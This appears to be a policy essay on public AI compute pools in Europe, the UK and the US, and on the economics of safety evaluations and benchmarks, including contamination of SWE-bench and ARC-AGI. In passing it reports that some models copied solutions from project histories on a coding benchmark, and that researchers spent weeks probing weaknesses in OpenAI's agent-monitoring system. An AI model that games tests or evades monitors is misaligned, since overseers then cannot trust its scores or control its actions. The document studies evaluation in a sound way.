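The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers for Europe, with half the money from the EU budget and half from participating states. Its AI Factories combine a machine suited to AI with staff who help people use it. EuroHPC puts the investment at €2.6 billion for 19 factories in 16 countries. Computing time is divided much like the funding. According to Davies and Vipra, EuroHPC reserves half for researchers across the EU and lets member states decide who uses the rest.

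Companies have their own track, which EuroHPC JU (2025) limits to 30% of the EuroHPC share. If that share is half of a machine, companies can get at most 15% of the machine's time through this track. Access is free for small and medium-sized AI firms, and winners of a European Innovation Council accelerator award get priority without further evaluation. A separate call is open to universities, research institutes, public authorities and companies.

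The industrial track has three levels:

- Playground is for beginners with small jobs. Managers check eligibility and technical fit within two working days and serve applicants in order of arrival.
- Fast Lane gives experienced users up to 50,000 chip-hours for at most three months, also in order of arrival. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days.
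- Large Scale is for projects that need more than 50,000 chip-hours, for up to a year. Evaluators compare applications after each of two deadlines a month.

At the first two levels, nobody compares the value of eligible companies' projects. This makes decisions quick, but low-value jobs can delay valuable ones, as they did in the free cluster. The cap on each award limits how much time any one poor project can take, but many poor projects can still apply.

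Serving people in order of arrival also makes excess demand hard to see. A pool that accepts nearly every eligible applicant may be as short of capacity as one that refuses half, but its shortage appears as slow jobs or late starts rather than as a refusal rate it can publish. Comparing a count of EuroHPC's awards with NAIRR's approval rate would therefore also require EuroHPC's waiting times.

Each award expires at the end of its term, so a company can't hold hours indefinitely. EuroHPC JU generally asks AI Factory users to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help with publicity events and submit a report when they finish. A report can reveal misuse, but only after the chip-hours have been used. These general duties are weaker than EuroHPC's earlier requirement that some companies publish their results. A start-up could meet the general duties and still keep its trained model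 secret.

### The British pool

The UK government pays for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about four times the number of H100-generation chips on NAIRR's federal list. The government plans to invest up to £2 billion in public compute until 2030, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Narayan (2026). The plan would expand AIRR twentyfold. A second machine, Dawn in Cambridge, provided 1,024 Intel chips until October 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, then replaced Dawn on its entry-level route with Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine.

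Companies using that route have to fund part of their projects themselves. For early research, free compute may cover at most 70% of a small firm's project costs and 50% of a large firm's, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The limits are lower for work closer to a product. The firm's contribution goes to its own project and doesn't pay for new chips, but it gives the firm less reason to submit a frivolous project.

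The Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million UK government programme to support British AI companies, can award start-ups time on Isambard-AI. When the government announced six recipients in April 2026, the unit obtained in return a right of first refusal on future investments in several of them. The awards are worth up to one million chip-hours per company, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

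Other users apply through routes of different sizes, which *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* summarises. The government added a larger route in 2026 with the *AI open access call*.

| Route | Who it serves | Chip-hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers and companies, especially first-time users | up to 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized businesses | up to 20,000 |
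| AI open access call | Researchers and companies in priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the unit selects | up to 1 million |

Gateway officials sort applications into three tiers every two weeks. They give time to the top tier first, favouring people who have not used AIRR before, and then to the middle tier until the hours run out. When too many applications are similar in quality, they choose partly by lottery. A lottery among applications that reviewers can't tell apart loses far less than the random quota in the queue example, and it saves them from arguing over tiny differences.

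The open access call had a budget of 8 million chip-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year of continuous running. Six requests of the maximum size would have used it up. Applicants had to review up to five rival proposals each, and the organisers automatically rejected anyone who missed the reviewing deadline. Rivals have a reason to mark each other down, so the organisers assigned proposals so that a reviewer's scores could not affect the ranking of their own application.

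The UK has the most detailed rules on unused time. A Gateway project must use its hours within three months and cannot postpone its start. If it has used more than 90% of them and still has time left, it can ask once for another 50%. This helps productive projects continue, but it also gives groups a reason to use the first 10,000 hours quickly, even on experiments of little value. On a mid-sized route that closed in January 2026, UKRI withheld the full award from newcomers until they had shown that their project worked, for example by using 10,000 chip-hours. The test guards against groups that can't use the machine, but it doesn't measure the results of their research.

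UKRI has a more flexible arrangement for a group of research fellows, who share 6 million chip-hours. Each fellow starts with 500,000, and the managers can pass hours that one fellow doesn't need to another (UKRI, *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*). Officials can see how projects use their time through a shared portal (Alam, 2025, *Status of UK AI Supercomputing*), so they could reassign hours more widely without waiting for final reports.

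The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for access to Isambard-AI was oversubscribed in its first year, when it supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users. The university does not give the ratio of hours requested to hours granted. Applicants could have asked for 10% more time than was available or ten times as much, and meeting that demand would require very different increases in capacity.

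### Is any of the time reserved for safety evaluations?

The UK reserves part of its AI Research Resource (AIRR) for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The government promised the institute a dedicated track in its Compute Roadmap of July 2025. The institute decides how to use its share, which can go to evaluations, risk analysis and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The institute's forerunner received priority access when AIRR launched in 2023, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. The roadmap does not give the size of the track.

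This arrangement serves only one evaluator, so a university group or a private testing company has to use the ordinary routes. In the American pool, Dahan and colleagues give "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of suitable work, but they don't describe any share reserved for it. The first 35 NAIRR awards, which the Department of Energy announced in *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), included work on AI safety. Evaluators can therefore win time there by persuading the same reviewers who judge projects in fields such as medical imaging.

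For evaluations before a model's release, the delay in getting access may matter more than the size of the award. An evaluator who learns in March that a developer will release a model in April can't wait for NAIRR, which can take up to three months. Even the UK's Gateway route takes about a month from application to access. EuroHPC's Fast Lane would be quick enough, but it is for small companies and start-ups.

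A reserved share avoids this delay but leaves chips idle between evaluations. The priority rule from the queue example would reduce that idle time, because other projects could use the chips until an evaluation arrived. The UK already has most of the legal means to apply such a rule, because the terms of its open access call let officials pause a project for "urgent national requirements".

### Are the machines large enough to test frontier models?

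For a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, the answer depends on who holds the weights. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, evaluators can run it on their own chips. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Each chip in Isambard-AI has about 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 21 chips could hold the model, and 32 chips, or 0.6% of the machine, would leave some memory to run it. A Gateway award of 10,000 chip-hours would keep 32 chips running for 13 days.

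Several of NAIRR's smaller clusters could also hold such a model. NSF also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that Antypas says lets scientists "probe and alter internals of trillion-parameter AI models". Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so NSF can afford to test the largest models even if it can't afford to train them. Some evaluations need more hardware. Retraining a model to see whether someone could remove its safeguards takes extra memory for the intermediate results, and testing a model on long tasks can use up chip-hours quickly.

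A public cluster helps much less with a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret. The evaluator sends questions to the developer's service, and the developer's chips do nearly all the computing. The evaluator may need some machines to score answers or to simulate an office network for the model to work in, but rented servers can usually do this. Adding chips to Isambard-AI would not let evaluators ask a closed model more questions. For that, they need an account, enough credit to pay for the answers and, for an unreleased model, the developer's permission.

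NAIRR can help evaluators get credit for using models because its partners donate access to models as well as chips, and its suppliers include OpenAI and Anthropic. However, an evaluator who uses donated access depends on the company whose model is being tested. NAIRR lets applicants hide their proposals from private suppliers only if they request only government-funded resources, so a company may learn of a planned test before it starts if the researcher requests donated access to its model. Using public money to pay for ordinary accounts would avoid the problem for models already on sale.

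### Clubs with administrators

All three pools are clubs run by administrators. EuroHPC's first two levels come closest to open access, because any eligible firm with a technically suitable project can join the line. But managers can still turn away firms from outside the participating countries, and awards end after a fixed time.

Officials, rather than users, hold the rights to manage these pools and to exclude people. British applicants review one another's proposals, but UKRI and the responsible ministry set the criteria and make the final decision. Suppliers have seats on NAIRR's matching committee. NAIRR's new operations centre will gather researchers' views, which is useful but gives them much less power than a vote on the rules would.

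Members share the costs of a club in Buchanan's theory, but taxpayers pay for a public computing pool. A newcomer therefore saves the existing users nothing and takes hours they could have used. Existing users have a reason to limit how many people join, while a government that has paid for the machine has a reason to show that many people benefit. The UK government has tried to resist the pressure to divide time among too many users, promising that AIRR would be "open to all" but that "capacity will not be spread thinly".

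More capacity won't settle that conflict by itself. If the 1,000 projects of Isambard-AI's first year had shared its time equally, each would have had between five and six chips running all year. With twenty times the capacity, 1,000 projects would have about 109 chips each, but if the managers admitted 20,000 projects, each would again have between five and six.

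## Are evaluation results and benchmarks public goods?

An evaluation report is a public good if it is on the open web and a club good if only some people may read it. A report that the evaluator sends only to the developer, under a confidentiality agreement, may be a club good available to just those two. The results are non-rival either way, so a test is worth more when more people can use them.

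### How much testing is worth paying for?

Samuelson's condition is that a group should keep buying a public good while the sum of everyone's marginal benefits exceeds the marginal cost. "Marginal" refers to one more unit, which here means one more test. At the efficient quantity the two sides are equal:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The benefits add up because everyone uses the same unit, which isn't the case for a private good such as a chip-hour.

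Suppose a test costs $1 million, and three developers, an insurer, a hospital chain and a government each value its result at $300,000. None of them will buy it alone, since the buyer would lose $700,000, but the result is worth $1.8 million to the six together. If a second $1 million test is worth $200,000 to each, they should buy that too, because its total value is $1.2 million. A third test worth $100,000 to each would not be worth buying. The efficient number of tests is therefore two, but the six will buy none if each acts alone.

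The six could split the bill for the first test at about $167,000 each. But anyone who stays out can still read the published report, so each has a reason to understate the report's value to them. The evaluator could instead keep the report confidential and sell it for $170,000 a copy, which would cover the cost if all six bought one. A university laboratory that values the report at $50,000 would then go without it, even though an extra copy costs nothing to produce.

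### AI safety as a global public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI safety as a whole. If a developer fixes a fault that could have disabled hospital computers around the world, every country benefits and nobody can exclude any of them from the benefit. Companies and governments therefore have a reason to free-ride on each other's efforts.

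Safety is different from what people need to produce it. Compute, funding and skilled staff are rival and excludable, while the knowledge that safety research produces is often neither. Even that knowledge can be excludable for a time, because a government may keep a safety tool secret to stay ahead of a competitor. The tool is then a club good, although the accidents it prevents might have harmed people anywhere.

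Free-riding does not always stop a group from getting a public good. Blomquist and colleagues use Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", in which at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. If the government in the example valued the result at $1.2 million, it would buy the test and the other five could read the report for free. A large state with many banks and power stations to protect may well be in this position.

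The paper also discusses objections to its framing. Companies that have to share their findings may invest less in producing them, and developing countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their growth. I think the most serious concern is that calling safety a global responsibility could make the leading developers and states less accountable for it. A factory that filters its smoke also provides a public good, but most people would expect it to buy the filter. The public-good argument explains why there is too little safety work, but it doesn't show that those who benefit should pay for it.

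### The best contributor, the total or the weakest

How free-riding works depends on how individual contributions combine. Blomquist and colleagues describe three cases, though they don't model them formally.

| Safety depends on | An example | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The best contributor | Inventing a method that reveals when a model is hiding an ability | Everyone waits for somebody else to pay for the first success |
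| The total effort | Searching hundreds of models for faults | Each contributor bears a cost whose benefits mostly go to others |
| The weakest contributor | Keeping thieves from copying a dangerous model that several companies hold | The least careful company determines how safe everyone is |

When only the best contribution counts, most of the group should free-ride, because inventing the same method twice adds nothing. The problem is getting one party to start, which a single rich funder can solve.

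When the benefit depends on the total amount of testing, each party has the usual incentive to free-ride. If each dollar of testing produces $1.80 of benefit, shared equally among six parties, the party that spends the dollar gets back only 30 cents. More beneficiaries don't help unless they also contribute.

When only the weakest contribution counts, a company can't rely on the others' efforts. If five companies guard their copies of a dangerous model well and the sixth does not, thieves will target the sixth, and the other five gain nothing by adding more security of their own. But the sixth may still do too little. If better security would cost it $1 million and be worth $300,000 to each of the six, it won't pay the full cost alone. The other five could each give it $140,000, leaving it with $300,000 to pay, but each would prefer that the other four cover the subsidy, so the incentive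 to free-ride now applies to the subsidy instead of the security.

The benefit of evaluation can depend on the best single effort, the total effort, or the weakest effort. Once one team discovers a flaw in a widely used model, others don't have to find it again, while checking hundreds of models depends on everyone's combined work. If one untested model could cause a disaster, safety depends on the developer that refuses testing, however many reports the others publish.

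### Results that are dangerous to publish

Non-rivalry also benefits attackers. If a report explains how testers got a model to give instructions for making a toxin, any number of attackers can read it. Samuelson's sum then has to include the harm as a negative benefit.

If fully publishing the $1 million test adds a 1% chance of an attack that would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million. The total benefit then falls from $1.8 million to $800,000, less than the test costs. The test is worth running only if the evaluator can avoid most of the danger while keeping most of the benefit. It could publish the finding that the safeguards failed, making the finding a public good, and send the method only to the developer, making the method a club good.

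Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries or rules for selective disclosure in such cases. They also point out that some safety findings help people build more capable models. Better methods for understanding a model's inner workings, for example, could help both those who oversee it and those who want to make it more powerful. They consider monitoring tools and incident response plans easier to share safely than research on alignment, which is the attempt to make models behave as people intend.

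The case for withholding a method usually weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw. With an open-weight model, it may never weaken, because people can keep using old copies. Secrecy also lets a developer hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is.

### What is a benchmark item worth?

Benchmarks are public goods according to Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, because one group's use of a benchmark doesn't prevent another group from using it. This is true of downloading the test items, but their own formula suggests that some uses do leave less for others. They value an item by how well it distinguishes between the best current models:

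value = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ has a single peak at zero, so an item is most useful when its difficulty matches the capability of the best models. An item that every model solves, or that none solves, can't help rank them. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become. It rises when the item or a close variant enters training data (contamination), or when developers tune their models to the benchmark's format.

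Esposito and Zhang don't specify φ. One function with the right shape is φ(x) = exp(−x²), which gives these values:

| | No exposure | Half exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty equals capability | 1 | 0.5 |
| Capability has risen by one unit | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Capability has risen by two units | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The size of a "unit" is arbitrary, so only the pattern matters. The benchmark's validity is the sum of its items' values, each weighted by the item's importance. In the model, halving the validity doubles the typical random error in a score. A three-point lead is convincing when the typical error is one point, but much less so when it is two.

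The formula gives each item a single level of exposure, even though one developer may have trained on the item and another may not. Contamination then raises the first developer's score, and repeating the test won't remove this bias. Esposito and Zhang include a separate term for such bias, but their equations don't link it to exposure.

### Worn out or outgrown

Benchmark items lose value in two ways. Each use exposes them further, which makes them less valuable, and growing model capability makes them obsolete whether or not anyone uses them. A benchmark is saturated when most of its items have become too easy for the best models. Esposito and Zhang describe both processes as depletion, but the formula keeps them separate.

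A benchmark resembles a common-pool resource only because it becomes less useful when models are exposed to its contents in training. Anyone can download a public benchmark, and a developer who trains on it or posts the answers online makes it a worse test for everyone else. Reading the items, or running a model on them without keeping a record, does no such damage. The rivalry is between training on an item and testing with it, because once a model has learned the answer, the item no longer measures whether the model could have worked it out.

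Contamination is a better reason to call a benchmark a commons than the one Garrido-Merchán gives, which is that curating it takes labour. Contamination damages the test items themselves, whereas curation only takes work from the maintainers. The damaged items also don't recover, as a fishery might after a few years of less fishing. The secrecy of a shared test depends on the weakest contributor, because restraint by most users achieves little if one of them posts the answers.

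Rules against training on test items can slow the items' exposure, but only new and harder items can keep a benchmark from becoming too easy as models improve. Esposito and Zhang give the example of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models surpassed the human score within 18 months of its release.

### Why private producers spend too little

Esposito and Zhang also offer a proof that private producers invest too little in keeping benchmarks valid. Let V be the value to society of a benchmark with validity B, and let C be the cost of investing an amount I in it. Society should increase I until the extra value equals the extra cost. A private producer keeps only a share α of the value, where α is less than 1, so it stops sooner:

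Society: V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Producer: α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

For example, suppose spending $I million creates $4√I million of value. Society does best when the producer spends $4 million, which creates $8 million of value. A producer that keeps half the value does best by spending $1 million, which creates only $4 million.

The proof is valid, but it assumes most of what it sets out to show. It assumes that a benchmark's producer bears all the cost and receives only part of the benefit, and such a producer will spend less. This assumption fits a university laboratory that gives its benchmark away better than it fits an AI developer, which can also use a benchmark to advertise its products.

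Esposito and Zhang extend the model to include firms that try to influence what a benchmark measures. Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 60 in law, while model B scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, B wins by 77.5 to 75, but if coding counts for 70%, A wins by 81 to 74.5. A's developer therefore has a reason to fund coding tests even if nobody needs another one. There can be too many benchmarks and, at the same time, too little investment in validity.

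They also argue that keeping a benchmark valid becomes more expensive as models improve, because few experts can write questions that the best models fail. Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through micro1. The premium over pay in their main job was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter. But micro1 makes money by supplying such experts, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that they are scarce and valuable. The data also cover training work as well as evaluation, and high pay for difficult tasks doesn't show how much a good benchmark item costs.

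### What happened to SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. It uses problems from 12 public software projects and the tests that the projects' programmers used to check their fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI rates this benchmark's contamination risk as high.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description. Others checked for features that the description didn't mention.

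That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in problems that a good programmer would also fail.

OpenAI also found contamination. It used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI competes on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones people trust, but it published examples that readers can check, including some from its own model.

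The original fixes were in public code that developers use to train coding models, so some exposure could have happened even if nobody had trained on the benchmark itself. A promise not to train on the benchmark wouldn't have prevented that exposure unless developers also removed the original code from their training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. The share of its 731 public tasks that the best models could solve had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Software agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. Reviewers disagreed about dozens of tasks even though they had the answers.

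These defects came from how the creators built the benchmark, rather than from exposure or growing capability, so restricting access wouldn't have fixed them. But contamination may also have been a problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

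Because the tasks were public, outsiders could find the defects too. In the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user reports checking every task, concluding that 15% to 24% were unsolvable, and getting no reply from the maintainers. Finding such errors benefits everyone who uses the benchmark, but the people who find or fix them get little reward.

OpenAI's July audit also gives a reason to doubt that upkeep will keep getting more expensive. The company says better models now make it practical to find flaws that used to cost too much to look for. Checking old items may become cheaper, even if writing good new ones becomes harder.

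### How hidden test sets work

A benchmark's owner can limit exposure by hiding the test items. The ARC Prize Foundation does this for ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people can solve without special training. In the first two versions, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation divides the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of its benchmark. The foundation publishes the training tasks but withholds two sets of 120 tasks each. It tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set and scores competition entries on the private set, which only a few trusted parties can access.

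A hidden test set, such as the ARC Prize Foundation's, is a club good because the foundation can refuse to test a model, and testing one more model takes little away from the others. But each test of a closed model carries a small risk of leaking the questions, because the foundation has to send them to the developer's servers. According to *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation requires developers not to retain the questions but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It gives the need to limit exposure as one reason it doesn't test every model.

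If each test had a 1% chance of leaking the question set, there would be about a 40% chance of a leak after 50 tests. If a new set cost $2 million, each test would impose an expected cost of $20,000 on everyone who relies on the benchmark. The risk of leaks works like crowding in Buchanan's clubs, so there is a best number of tests, just as there is a best club size. The foundation publishes its scores, however, so the results remain a public good even though the questions are not.

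A developer can also learn from a score without seeing the questions. If it submits ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, it has tuned the model to the test. The foundation therefore tells developers not to treat its evaluations as a development tool.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, consider this kind of decay inevitable when enough depends on a score. They support withholding test data but expect it only to delay the problem. They go too far in claiming that models adapt during evaluation, since running a test doesn't normally change a model's weights. But developers choose and train models with scores in mind, which can have the same effect more slowly.

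Even when a benchmark's test items are hidden, its public examples can reveal their style. Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour codes in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. They take this as strong evidence that the model's training included plenty of ARC data. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, practising on the public ones can raise a model's score on the hidden ones, though Chollet and colleagues can't say by how much.

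Public scores are even harder to interpret. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Two of the models came out after the games became public, so their training data may have included the games. The paper concludes only that the public set is saturated.

The foundation watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. If a model has memorised public tasks, it should do better on them than on hidden ones of the same difficulty, so a shrinking gap can mean that the hidden set has leaked too. The foundation also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, which helps with both exposure and obsolescence.

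### What secrecy costs

OpenAI could audit the SWE-bench benchmarks because it could read the problems, the tests and the official solutions. Only the owner and its chosen reviewers can audit a hidden benchmark. Three experts had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, but the set still contained dozens of serious flaws. A hidden benchmark that passed the same review could easily contain as many, and outsiders would not know about them.

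ARC Prize has some protection against this. Chollet and colleagues report that at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, so none is impossible. An outside panel of three academics reviews the foundation's methods, but it doesn't review every result. The foundation accepts donations from AI companies and says that donors get no privileged access to the hidden tasks.

Epoch AI has not published most of the problems in FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withholds some so that it can test OpenAI's models on problems OpenAI hasn't seen. Members of a club can have different rights, but a comparison between developers is less convincing when one has seen more of the test than the others.

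Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping current items secret but telling the public who wrote them, how the owner checks for contamination and when it retires old items. This would make it harder for a developer to influence the benchmark unnoticed. But these disclosures wouldn't reveal that a particular test demands a function name the problem never mentions.

Secrecy can also leave important models untested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required user data to be retained and ARC Prize didn't want to hand over its hidden questions. The public can lose a result in this way even if neither side acts in bad faith.

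*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this conflict a "mutual privacy problem", in which the evaluator and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator can avoid the problem with an open-weight model by running the test on its own machines, but with a closed model, one side has to trust the other or they have to find a third party that both trust.

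Retired test items are easier to make public. Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation framework should have an expiry date. A benchmark's owner could publish the items on that date, when they have lost most of their value as a test, so that outsiders could look for mistakes and correct old scores. But developers could train on the retired items, so the next hidden set would have to be different enough that this training wouldn't help.

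## Is the capacity to carry out evaluations a common-pool resource?

Anyone can read a published evaluation, but the people and machines that produce one can't do other work at the same time. Evaluation capacity consists of expert staff, compute, secure facilities, access to the model and time before its release. An evaluator usually needs all five, so a shortage of one can leave the others idle.

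| Part of capacity | Does one use leave less for others? | Who can refuse | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Yes | The evaluator that employs them | Private good |
| Compute | Yes | Whoever runs or rents out the chips | Private good |
| Secure facilities | Only when they are full | The owner | Club good |
| Access to the model | Only when the developer limits the number of queries | The developer | Club good |
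| Time before release | No, if several teams can test at once | The developer | Club good |

Someone can easily refuse access to each of these, so evaluation capacity isn't normally a common-pool resource. It could become one if a public body had to test every model for free. At present, developers' control over access and time probably limits testing more than overuse does.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because nobody needs permission to test them once the developer has published the weights. By then, however, it is too late for pre-release testing.

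### What an evaluation costs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and spent about $40,000 on computing, or $1.84 a run. Costs varied widely, partly because the most expensive model cost 150 times as much as the cheapest for each unit of text it read.

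GAIA, one of the nine benchmarks, tests agents on questions that require web search and reasoning. Running one agent through it once cost up to $2,829, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which took the figure from the project's live leaderboard. Spending more didn't guarantee a better score. An agent that cost about that much got 28.5% of the answers right, while another got 57.6% for $1,686.

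Evaluators can greatly shorten ordinary question-and-answer tests. Models tend to differ on only a small share of the questions, so a few well-chosen ones can reproduce the ranking. Researchers cut one test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent tests are harder to shorten because each task is long and the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. With fewer tasks, chance affects the score more. The best method that Hugging Face describes keeps only the tasks that past agents passed 30% to 70% of the time, and it reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The $2,829 run would still cost between about $800 and $1,400.

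Repeating a test to average out luck has the opposite effect. Eight repetitions of the whole $40,000 exercise would cost about $320,000.

Sharing could save some of this money, because companies, academics and auditors often pay to run the same test on the same model. Hugging Face claims that reusing each expensive result once would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. Its own figures make this doubtful for tests of agents, because reuse would halve the bill and the best shortening method already saves 50% to 71%. But evaluators can do both. A shared record of each run also lets outsiders look for mistakes.

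Shared software also saves staff time. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and that the common system they built for running benchmarks cut this to hours. They published the system, so it's a public good that lets everyone do more with their staff time, which is rival.

That staff time is expensive. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job listing for the non-profit evaluator METR, gives a salary of $285,548 to $503,116. At the midpoint, six weeks of one person's work costs about $45,000 before benefits and office space, slightly more than the computing cost for all 21,730 agent runs.

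Some tests also need special materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder test of hacking skill, based on unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp's chief executive said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

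### How large is the field?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The paper says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has "substantially fewer resources" but gives no figure. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that focuses on deception by models, has about 15 to 20 staff.

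Private evaluators are growing quickly. METR's *Updates* page says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its contributions for the whole of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to its tax filing, as reported by CNBC (2026). The comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because donors may spread their commitments over several years. Still, $71 million is a large sum for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had asked for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. At the midpoint of the advertised salary, $71 million would pay 180 researchers for a year. METR may now have more difficulty finding and training people than paying them.

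The number of evaluators can overstate how many tests the field can run. If 200 evaluators each worked 40 weeks a year and a test took six staff-weeks (one staff-week is one person working for one week), they could complete more than 1,300 tests a year, far more than the number of frontier models released. But most evaluators also do research and build new tests, and an expert on viruses can't easily replace an expert on hacking. Staff time, like chip-hours, also can't be stored, so a quiet week in February doesn't add capacity for a busy one in March.

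### Twelve staff-weeks for three releases

Suppose an evaluator has a team of six, and three developers each tell it they will release a model in two weeks. The team has 12 staff-weeks before the releases. Testing a model properly takes six staff-weeks, so testing all three would take 18. The team can test two models properly and leave the third untested, or give each model four staff-weeks.

One project can realistically take six staff-weeks. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

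Which choice is better depends on how hard the flaws are to find. Suppose that the first two staff-weeks of any test go to setting it up. A full test then leaves four staff-weeks for looking for flaws and a thin one leaves two. If each model has one serious flaw, and each staff-week of looking has a chance p of finding it, the chance of finding it in n staff-weeks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This gives the average number of flaws the team finds:

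| Chance of finding a flaw per staff-week | Two full tests | Three thin tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| 29% | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Thin tests of all three models work better when flaws are easy to find, because the last two staff-weeks of a full test add little. When flaws are hard to find, the team should test two models fully. This assumes the three models are equally dangerous. If the team can tell which is the least dangerous, it has a stronger reason to leave that one out.

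A limited test can also mislead people more than no test. A developer whose model received four staff-weeks of testing can say that outside experts tested it, and few readers will know how much the experts had to leave out.

The team's time is rival in either case, but the evaluator decides who gets it. The evaluator could avoid the choice if the developers gave three weeks' notice instead of two, since six people working for three weeks provide all 18 staff-weeks. The shortage therefore depends on the developers' timetable as much as on the size of the team.

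### Who decides how much time and access evaluators get?

Developers usually set both. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely get access to a model more than a few weeks before its launch. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

Several teams can test the same model during the same ten days, so time before release isn't rival in the way that staff time is. But a shorter period makes staff scarcer. A test that takes six staff-weeks, or 30 working days of one person's time, needs an average of 1.5 people if the evaluator has 20 working days. With only four working days, it needs 7.5 people, who must be able to divide the task between them. Some work can't be divided, such as a series of experiments in which the design of each depends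 on the result of the last.

A developer has a reason to offer too little time for testing, because each extra day delays its sales, while much of the benefit of finding a flaw goes to people who will never pay the developer. This is the provision problem from the theory of public goods.

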